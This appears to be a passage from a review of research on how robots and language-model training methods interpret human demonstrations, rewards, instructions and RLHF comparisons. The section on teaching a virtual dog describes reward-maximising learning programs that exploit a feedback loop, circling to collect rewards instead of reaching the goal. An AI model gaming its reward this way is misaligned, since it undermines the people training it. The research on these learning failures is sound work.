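Both differences in the ratings are significant, although the printed confidence interval for the smaller one includes zero, apparently because a minus sign is missing. The ratings were lowest when there was no object at all, whereas they should have been highest there if people simply looked for the absence of a practical purpose.

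Gong and colleagues favour an "envelope theory", in which the viewer recognises a practical action inside the message, over a "parallel theory", in which practical and communicative explanations compete. For example, if someone on the phone in a car mimes turning a knob to ask for the music to be turned down, a passenger who doesn't recognise the action will miss the request. In line with the envelope theory, when the object was absent or untouched, the actions that more viewers recognised also received higher ratings. But the causation could be reversed, since viewers who think someone is telling them something may try harder to find a meaning.

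The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the two theories, because the participants had different information. The island participants had learned that walking patterns could be signals and that about half of the videos contained one. They also knew that the patterns were prearranged, so a signal didn't have to resemble anything. The obvious explanation for a pointless walk was therefore that it was a signal. The students had no such information, so for them an unrecognisable movement could have been a stretch or a fidget.

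Joint inference can account for both cases. A movement is evidence of communication only if a communicator is more likely to make it than someone who isn't communicating. Miming a drink is a strange way to drink whether or not a mug is in view, but it is a good way to refer to drinking only when the mug is there. A sensible communicator would therefore be less likely to choose the mime when there is no mug.

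People usually demonstrate with the object in hand, and in that version the average rating was close to the middle of the scale. People might still recognise real teaching in such cases, because teachers often slow down, exaggerate and repeat their movements, whereas the actress made the same movement in all three versions. A study of how people recognise teaching would need to vary the movement while keeping the mug in her hand.

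### Signalling without a detour

An action that achieves its goal efficiently can still be informative, though both theories treat it as a weak signal. *Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) gives the example of an office worker who wants his boss to see that he is going to the copy room. Without going out of his way, he can take the corridor that leads only there instead of one that also leads to the break room.

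In one experiment, 80 people moved a marker to one of three fruits on a grid. One group only had to reach the target, while the other group, the signallers, also had to make it easy for a later observer to guess which fruit it was. The layouts allowed them to do this without taking extra steps. The signallers took no more steps than the others (p = .83), and 94% of all the paths were as short as possible. Among those shortest paths, a model observer could identify the right fruit sooner from the ones the signallers chose. The few inefficient paths looked like mistakes, such as overshooting and turning back.

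Another 41 people watched 24 paths and rated whether each player had been signalling. The more often signallers had produced a path, the higher its average rating (r = .65), so a path doesn't have to be inefficient to look like a signal. The correlation uses ratings averaged over all 41 people, so a single observer would probably do worse. The participants also knew that some players had been signalling, and Royka and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show whether people would notice efficient signals without being told to expect them.

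They propose that people move inefficiently only when an efficient movement would not reveal the goal. The earlier claim that communicative movements reveal the lack of an outside goal therefore applies best to gestures with no other purpose. To recognize teaching, an observer instead has to judge whether the person keeps choosing the more informative of several reasonable actions.

Sometimes a signal works even if the observer doesn't realise that someone is signalling. Royka and colleagues describe someone who walks behind a stranger late at night and crosses the street early so that the stranger won't feel followed. The stranger can be reassured without realising that the other person crossed for that reason. Similarly, a literal learner can benefit from teaching without recognising it. The standard IRL algorithm, for example, learned more from Show paths than from Do paths. Recognising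 that someone is teaching matters more when the learner must also interpret what the teacher left out.

### Does the teacher know, and mean well?

A learner who is sure that someone is teaching must still decide how far to trust the lesson, which psychologists call epistemic trust. Ho and colleagues connect their uncertain observer to a 2012 model by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues of how children reason about other people's knowledge and intentions. In such cases, the learner is unsure whether the person knows the truth and whether they want to help.

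The park example shows why these doubts are hard to resolve from a demonstration alone. Suppose someone says "Watch me" to a newcomer and is equally likely to be a helpful expert, a well-meaning visitor who doesn't know the rule and picks a route at random, or a deceiver who knows the rule and always does the opposite of what a strict teacher would do. Whichever route the person takes, the newcomer's belief that the rules allow grass stays at 1/2, because the expert's and the deceiver's opposite choices cancel out.

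Now suppose that a park keeper tells the newcomer the rule. If the demonstration was right, the person is an expert with probability 2/3 and an ignorant visitor with probability 1/3. If the same person then walks on the grass in another park, the probability that grass is allowed there is 5/6. If the demonstration was wrong, the person cannot be a helpful expert, and the odds are two to one in favour of a deceiver over an ignorant visitor. A second wrong demonstration makes the odds four to one. The newcomer can learn whom to trust only by finding out the truth from someone else. The children in the study by Gweon and colleagues had this kind of check because they already knew about the functions that the teacher left out.

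How people look for information is another clue to what they know, but it can mislead. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger point out in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* that ignorant people often ignore information that takes too much effort to get, while knowledgeable people often confirm what they already know when it is convenient. Someone may stop to read a sign beside the path despite already knowing the rule, or may not walk across the park to read a distant sign despite having no idea what it says. An observer therefore has to consider how much effort the information required before judging what the person knew.

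### Could a robot detect teaching?

Fisac and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, and Milli and Dragan all decided in advance whether their robots would expect teaching. Milli and Dragan also tried a mixture of the two models, but it did not improve the robot's guesses, and it cannot detect whether a person is teaching. It blends the models separately at each step, so ten informative steps do not make the robot more likely to treat the eleventh as teaching. Joint inference over a whole path would make that more likely.

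The coloured-tile data give some idea of how well such a detector might work. Milli and Dragan's check of which model fitted each person better would correctly classify about 90% of the people who were just doing the task and 70% of those who were supposed to be teaching, or about 80% overall if the two groups were equally large. But the check relied on eight paths per person and on knowing which colours were safe, and a robot that needs a demonstration to learn the colours would have less information.

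The result would also be less useful where teaching is rare. If one person in ten is teaching, a detector with those success rates would correctly label 7% of all the people it watches as teachers and wrongly label another 9%, so more than half of the people it labels as teachers would just be doing the task. The starting estimate P(m) therefore matters, and a robot that took it from a laboratory study in which half the people were teaching would label far too many people as teachers.

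A robot that relied on body movement would face the problem that McEllin and colleagues found with the xylophone, where no movement cue was unique to teaching. Language models have played a smaller part in this research so far. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to classify the viewers' written descriptions by whether they mentioned a practical action and whether it was the right one. They did not give the model the clips or use it to judge whether the actress was communicating.

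### When detection fails

A short demonstration may contain too little evidence to tell whether someone is teaching. If grass is allowed and someone walks on it every time, an observer who starts with even odds needs five crossings to be 95% sure that this is a strict teacher rather than a literal walker. For a soft teacher with α = 1, the observer needs eight. If grass is forbidden, no number of crossings is enough. The first crossing on the pavement lowers the probability of teaching to 2/5, and further ones gradually bring it back to 1/2 as the observer becomes nearly certain of the rule.

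Clumsy people cause the opposite error, because their mistakes can look like signals. Suppose a teacher loops over a safe tile on 40% of boards and a careful literal player does so on 2%. If teaching and literal play were equally likely beforehand, seeing a loop raises the probability of teaching from 50% to 95%. If the literal player is clumsy and loops by accident on 30% of boards, the same loop raises it only to 57%. An observer who expects everyone to be careful will be far too confident that a clumsy player is teaching. This could easily happen with people who control a robot remotely, such as the non-experts who added toppings to ice cream.

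The observer can correct for this by learning how the person usually moves. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose in *Beyond rationality* that people judge the efficiency of someone's movements against that person's own baseline, since mood and habits affect how everyone moves. A player who also loops over white tiles, which everyone knows are safe, is probably just clumsy. But an observer needs time to establish a baseline, so this helps little when the demonstration is short.

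Efficient teachers are hard to detect for a different reason. When two first moves are equally short, someone who isn't signalling will make the more informative one half the time by chance. If signallers always make the informative move, seeing it once raises the probability of signalling from 1/2 to only 2/3, as a single crossing on the grass does. Eight informative choices in a row would raise the odds from even to 256 to 1. If only one action is efficient, however, the teacher and the person doing the task may do the same thing.

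That matters when the learner has to interpret an omission. In the museum, a squeak sounded the same whether the experimenter was teaching a child or amusing herself, and children could tell the difference only from what she said and whom she addressed. A signal outside the action can therefore reveal more about whether someone is teaching than the action itself. Suppose people catch a newcomer's eye before 80% of lessons in the park but before only 10% of ordinary crossings. Eye contact then raises the probability that the person is a strict teacher from 1/2 to 8/9. If that person takes the pavement, the newcomer's belief that grass is allowed falls to about 5%, compared with 20% without the eye contact. In a friendlier park, where people catch a stranger's eye before 40% of ordinary crossings just to say hello, the belief falls only to 14%.

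## Which assumption fits which kind of human data?

A robot watching a stranger may have to infer whether the stranger is teaching from only eye contact and a few movements. People who collect data for an AI system usually know more about how each person came to produce it. They can ask whether the person knew about the learner, wanted it to learn something, and could foresee what it would conclude. Someone who doesn't know about the learner cannot be teaching it, although they may be teaching someone else. If a person wants to teach the learner but misjudges what it will conclude, a pedagogic learner may misread the lesson.

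The typical answers vary with the kind of data, and every row has exceptions:

| Data | Did the person know about the learner? | Did they want it to learn? | Could they foresee what it would infer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving or text | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| A push, or a press of the off switch | Usually | Not necessarily | Partly |
| Rewards and punishments | Yes | Yes | Often not |
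| Demonstrations made for a robot | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Instructions in words | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if both see the same things |
| Paid comparisons of two answers | Yes | It varies | Rarely |

### Recordings meant for someone else

A commuter whose car records every turn is only trying to get to work, so the literal assumption is the natural one. The closest experimental equivalent is the Do group in the coloured-tile task, and the literal model suited most of that group. But drivers also signal to one another. A driver who edges forward at a junction may be showing others that she intends to go. A learner that treats this movement only as a step towards her goal could wrongly infer that she prefers to wait partly in the road.

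Text is further from literal behaviour, because writers choose their words for a reader and leave out what the reader already knows. A recipe writer tells the cook to add two eggs but doesn't mention removing the shells. A model that treated recipes as a complete record of what cooks do would infer that the shells go in too. The writer is teaching an adult cook, without the model in mind, so the model should infer what an adult cook would. Preschoolers seemed to make a similar allowance when Bonawitz and colleagues had them watch a lesson meant for their parent.

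### What a push tells a robot

When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the robot knows that the person knows it is there. The person may still care only about the laptop. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to interpret pushes, demonstrations, comparisons and even switching the robot off. The robot treats each as a choice from a set of options and assumes Boltzmann behaviour, where a higher β again means fewer mistakes:

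P(person chooses c | r) ∝ exp(β × value of what c leads to, under reward function r)

The robot has to know what options the person had, since a choice is informative only in comparison with what the person rejected. For a demonstration, the options are all the routes the person could have taken. For a push on the robot's arm, they include every other push and leaving the arm alone.

People also choose which type of feedback to give. Suppose a robot has made a mistake and assigns equal probability to the mistake being minor or serious. If the person can only press an off switch, and would do so for half of minor mistakes and all serious ones, a press raises the probability of a serious mistake to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. If the person could also push the robot's arm, and would therefore press the switch for only 10% of minor mistakes and 90% of serious ones, a press raises the probability to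 90%. But if the person was too far away to reach the arm, the correct probability is 67%, and a robot that assumes they could reach it will overestimate the chance that the mistake was serious.

This formula is a literal model because it scores an option by its results for the task, without counting what the robot will learn. It suits a person who grabs the robot's arm to save a laptop, but it works less well for someone who pushes the arm away three times to teach the robot something.

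### Why praise can send a dog in circles

Rewards and punishments are easy for a reinforcement learning program to interpret only if the person gives them as incentives, because the program is built to collect as much reward as possible. A person might instead use a treat to mean "that was right". In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which way people use them.

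They compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner chooses the actions that will bring it the most feedback in total, now and later. An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | actions, target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

In the simplest version, it expects the teacher to reward every action that belongs to the target behaviour and punish every other action. The two learners often end up doing the same thing, but not in this task, where people taught a virtual dog to walk home without entering the garden:

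| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Path | House |
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. The dog goes up, up and right, and earns 3 points. It then goes down into the garden and down again, losing 2. Finally, it goes left to the start and earns 1, because leaving the garden is correct. The loop earns 2 points in total, and the dog can repeat it. With ten steps in a day, a dog that walks straight home earns 4 points, while one that does the loop first earns 6. An action-signalling dog learns the way home from the same feedback.

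In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for the six steps of that loop added up to +1.20 on average. A shock might bother a dog more than a treat pleases it, so Ho and colleagues also asked which combinations a dog would accept. By each person's own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth exploiting. The same was true of 36 of 40 people who used a purely physical scale (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and 35 of 40 who used a purely verbal one (scolding and praise).

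These loops show that people were not designing incentives for a dog that plans ahead, but it is less clear what their feedback meant. Only 15 of the 39 people followed the predicted pattern of rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even a step backwards, which neither theory had predicted. The loops could also come from teachers who think that dogs care only about the next treat. Such teachers could reward every correct step as an incentive without expecting the dog to plan a loop.

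A better test is how people respond when a learner goes round in circles to collect rewards. In the third set of experiments, people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Four programs maximised reward and two treated feedback as signals. In the first experiment of this set, with 180 people, all six programs learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as signals reliably learned to enter the house. The others kept collecting rewards along the way. People did not respond by giving the reward-maximisers less reward (p = .86), and they gave slightly more to the ones that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting rewards. People had the same trouble when the programs made no random moves and when the learners appeared as preschool children instead of dogs.

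A reward-maximiser could learn the task. A simulated teacher successfully taught all six programs by giving rewards only for reaching the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards. Real teachers could have used the same method, but they mostly didn't.

People did reduce their rewards when a dog kept succeeding. In an experiment with 41 people, a preprogrammed dog walked home perfectly for seven consecutive days and then performed the loop. Feedback for the loop averaged +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, although correct steps along the path still earned rewards. People therefore remove some of the danger over time, but a reward-maximising learner may have started looping long before then.

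Other work fits the communicative reading. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that does no harm but makes its message clear to work as well as one that hurts. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms that interpret feedback as discrete messages whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. The strategy matters most when the trainer is silent. Silence means the action was right if the trainer only punishes mistakes, but wrong if the trainer only rewards successes. A program that records silence as a reward of zero loses this information in both cases.

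For this kind of data, taking the feedback at face value is the dangerous assumption. The learner can remove the loop by treating a reward as a sign that an action was right, without an elaborate model of teaching.

### Showing and telling

A pedagogic assumption seems to fit people who demonstrate something for a robot better than it fits anyone else, because they know about the learner and want it to learn. But in the coloured-tile task, some of the people who were supposed to be teaching behaved more like literal demonstrators. In another game, most demonstrators did only things that a literal player would also do.

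In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people online as teachers and learners. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while colour showed the size of the gain or loss. Only the teacher could see these values. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the same round while the learner watched.

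The teacher's points in the replay did not count, so a teacher could have picked up a single object just to show what it was worth. Most played for the highest score instead. Their totals did not differ detectably from those of people who played alone and could see the values (p = .35), and the less successful replays showed no clear teaching strategy. Eight seconds may have been too short to plan a lesson, and the learner could already see from good play which objects to go for. Still, we can't conclude that a demonstration contains deliberate signals just because it was made for a learner.

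The main question was what happens when teacher and learner do not see the same things. Half of the teachers saw the learner's screen next to their own, and half saw only the values, without shapes or colours. These are the learners' average final scores:

| | Teacher also saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 100 | 59 |
| **Demonstration** | 98 | 105 |

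People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chatting with a teacher who could not see the shapes and colours was no better than having no teacher. The interaction between the two factors was significant (p < .01). Teachers who shared the learner's view could state a general rule, such as that pink was very good. The others could only describe locations, so advice like "top left corner is the best" was useless in the next round. A demonstrator did not need a shared vocabulary, because he only had to collect the valuable objects and the learner could see that they were pink circles.

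Demonstration was robust here because the learner could see the features that determined the values. In the five-tile example by Haug and colleagues, the learner could not see those features, and could still make the worst possible mistake after the teacher behaved optimally. A designer therefore has to know whether the teacher or the learner is missing information before relying on demonstrations.

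Demonstrations also leave more to infer than language does. If the teacher picks up a pink circle, the learner cannot tell whether pink objects, circles or only pink circles are valuable, whereas the teacher could specify this in one sentence. Sumers and colleagues found some evidence that demonstrations conveyed less of this detail. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) then studied when and why language outperforms demonstration, beginning with an experiment on 416 people.

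When people give instructions in words, they also expect the listener to notice what they leave out, more than they do with other kinds of data. A pedagogic assumption therefore suits instructions, as it did the friend's remark about eating "some of the pizza". But a robot should not also assume that the speaker knows what the robot can see. The chat teachers' failures show how harmful that assumption can be.

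### People who compare answers for pay

Comparisons of answers are one of the main sources of human feedback for language models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for correcting undesirable speech that models pick up from their training text. In RLHF, paid annotators rank a model's possible outputs. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

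The usual formula for the reward model is a literal one. It assumes that annotators tend to pick the answer they value more, with some noise:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose an annotator would pick the shorter of two answers 40% of the time if she followed her own taste, but she thinks the model rambles, so she picks the shorter one 90% of the time to correct it. The formula would score the short answer 0.41 points below the long one based on her taste, but scores it 2.20 points above based on her actual choices. The finished model may then become much terser than she wanted.

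There is good evidence that people act differently when they know they are training an AI, but it comes from a bargaining game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments and told some of the players that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people and stakes of $1 to $6, according to the WashU news report *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Players who were training the AI changed their choices to make it propose fair splits, even when they would not benefit. The same researchers had reported in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that people would give up money for this purpose.

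They may not have planned a lesson in the way the pedagogic models describe, however. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues had some participants train an AI that would later respond to proposals, including the participants' own. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they acted on intuition rather than deliberation. But participants may have thought ahead and rejected unfair offers to teach the AI to do the same. Under either interpretation, a learner that assumed every trainer was maximising their own future earnings would have misread their choices.

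In the 2024 study, participants who had trained the AI played again after hearing that their choices would no longer be used for training, and they kept up their changed behaviour. Data that looks literal may therefore come from someone who has acquired a teacher's habits, which is a problem for anyone who sorts data by whether people knew about the learner.

The literal and pedagogic models also both assume that the annotator has a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have none and make up an answer on the spot from whatever cues are available. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers were biased, so collecting more of them would not remove the bias. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Deep Reinforcement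 Learning* (2026), a tutorial, adds that judgements vary with instructions, fatigue and interface design. When an annotator is guessing, both models are wrong, and it is better to give the answer less weight.

People also choose the examples they put in a language model's prompt. Suppose a user wants a model to pick out complaints and pastes in three, all about late deliveries. If she chose them to define the task, perhaps only complaints about deliveries count, but if they were the first three in the inbox, the model can infer little from them about where the category ends. People make this distinction, as they did in Shafto and colleagues' card game, but neither that experiment nor the studies of annotators show whether language models do too. A user can avoid the problem by saying how she chose the examples.

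### Agreeing on the meaning in advance

A designer can tell people how the learner will interpret their feedback, or give them an interface that leaves less to interpret, rather than guess what they mean. One simple design gives each kind of message its own channel. Thomaz and Breazeal found in 2008 that when people had a separate button for encouraging a robot, they used its feedback button less for encouragement. In their kitchen pilot, Malik and colleagues told people which robot assumed it was being taught. Explaining what makes a demonstration informative can also help, as it did for some of the teachers in Cakmak and Lopes's study.

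Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this approach for comparisons. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid, where each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and the destination earned 50. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination. In one clip, it drives three moves away and picks up a coin, scoring −2. In the other, it drives three moves closer, scoring −3.

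Which clip is better depends on what the person is judging. The first has the higher "partial return", which is the sum of the points in the clip. The second has the lower "regret", which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. The best possible total from the start is 44. The vehicle can still reach 44 after the second clip, but only 39 after the first. If a person prefers the second clip for this reason and the learner assumes they judged by partial return, the learner will conclude that coins are bad.

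The researchers tried to bring people's answers into line with one model or the other in several ways:

| What they changed | People per group | Answers closer to partial return? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant number next to each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Trained people to judge by it | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Trained people, then gave them a different game | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | No |
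| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes (p < .05) | Slightly, but not significantly |

Showing people the number is a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Training people and changing the wording of the question are practical. The wording change in the last row replaced the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with one about immediate outcomes or one about better decision-making, and its effects were small. The statistical tests also count answers rather than people. Since 50 answers from one person are not independent, the p values for groups of nine or ten people overstate the evidence.

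Getting people to follow the model usually also helped the learner infer reward functions that led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the control groups. The exception was training people to judge by partial return in the same game, which made their answers fit the model better but made the learned reward functions worse. Even when people and the learner interpret the answers the same way, the learner can still do poorly if those answers leave too many reward functions possible.

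It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models involves a single answer rather than a sequence of decisions, so the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. They expect their methods to matter more when models do longer tasks.

People may also find the intended interpretation too demanding. Participants trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating when they moved on to the new game, and their answers were no closer to regret than the control group's. A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the vehicle game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points along the way. The question significantly shifted their answers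 only towards regret, the model it was not meant to encourage.
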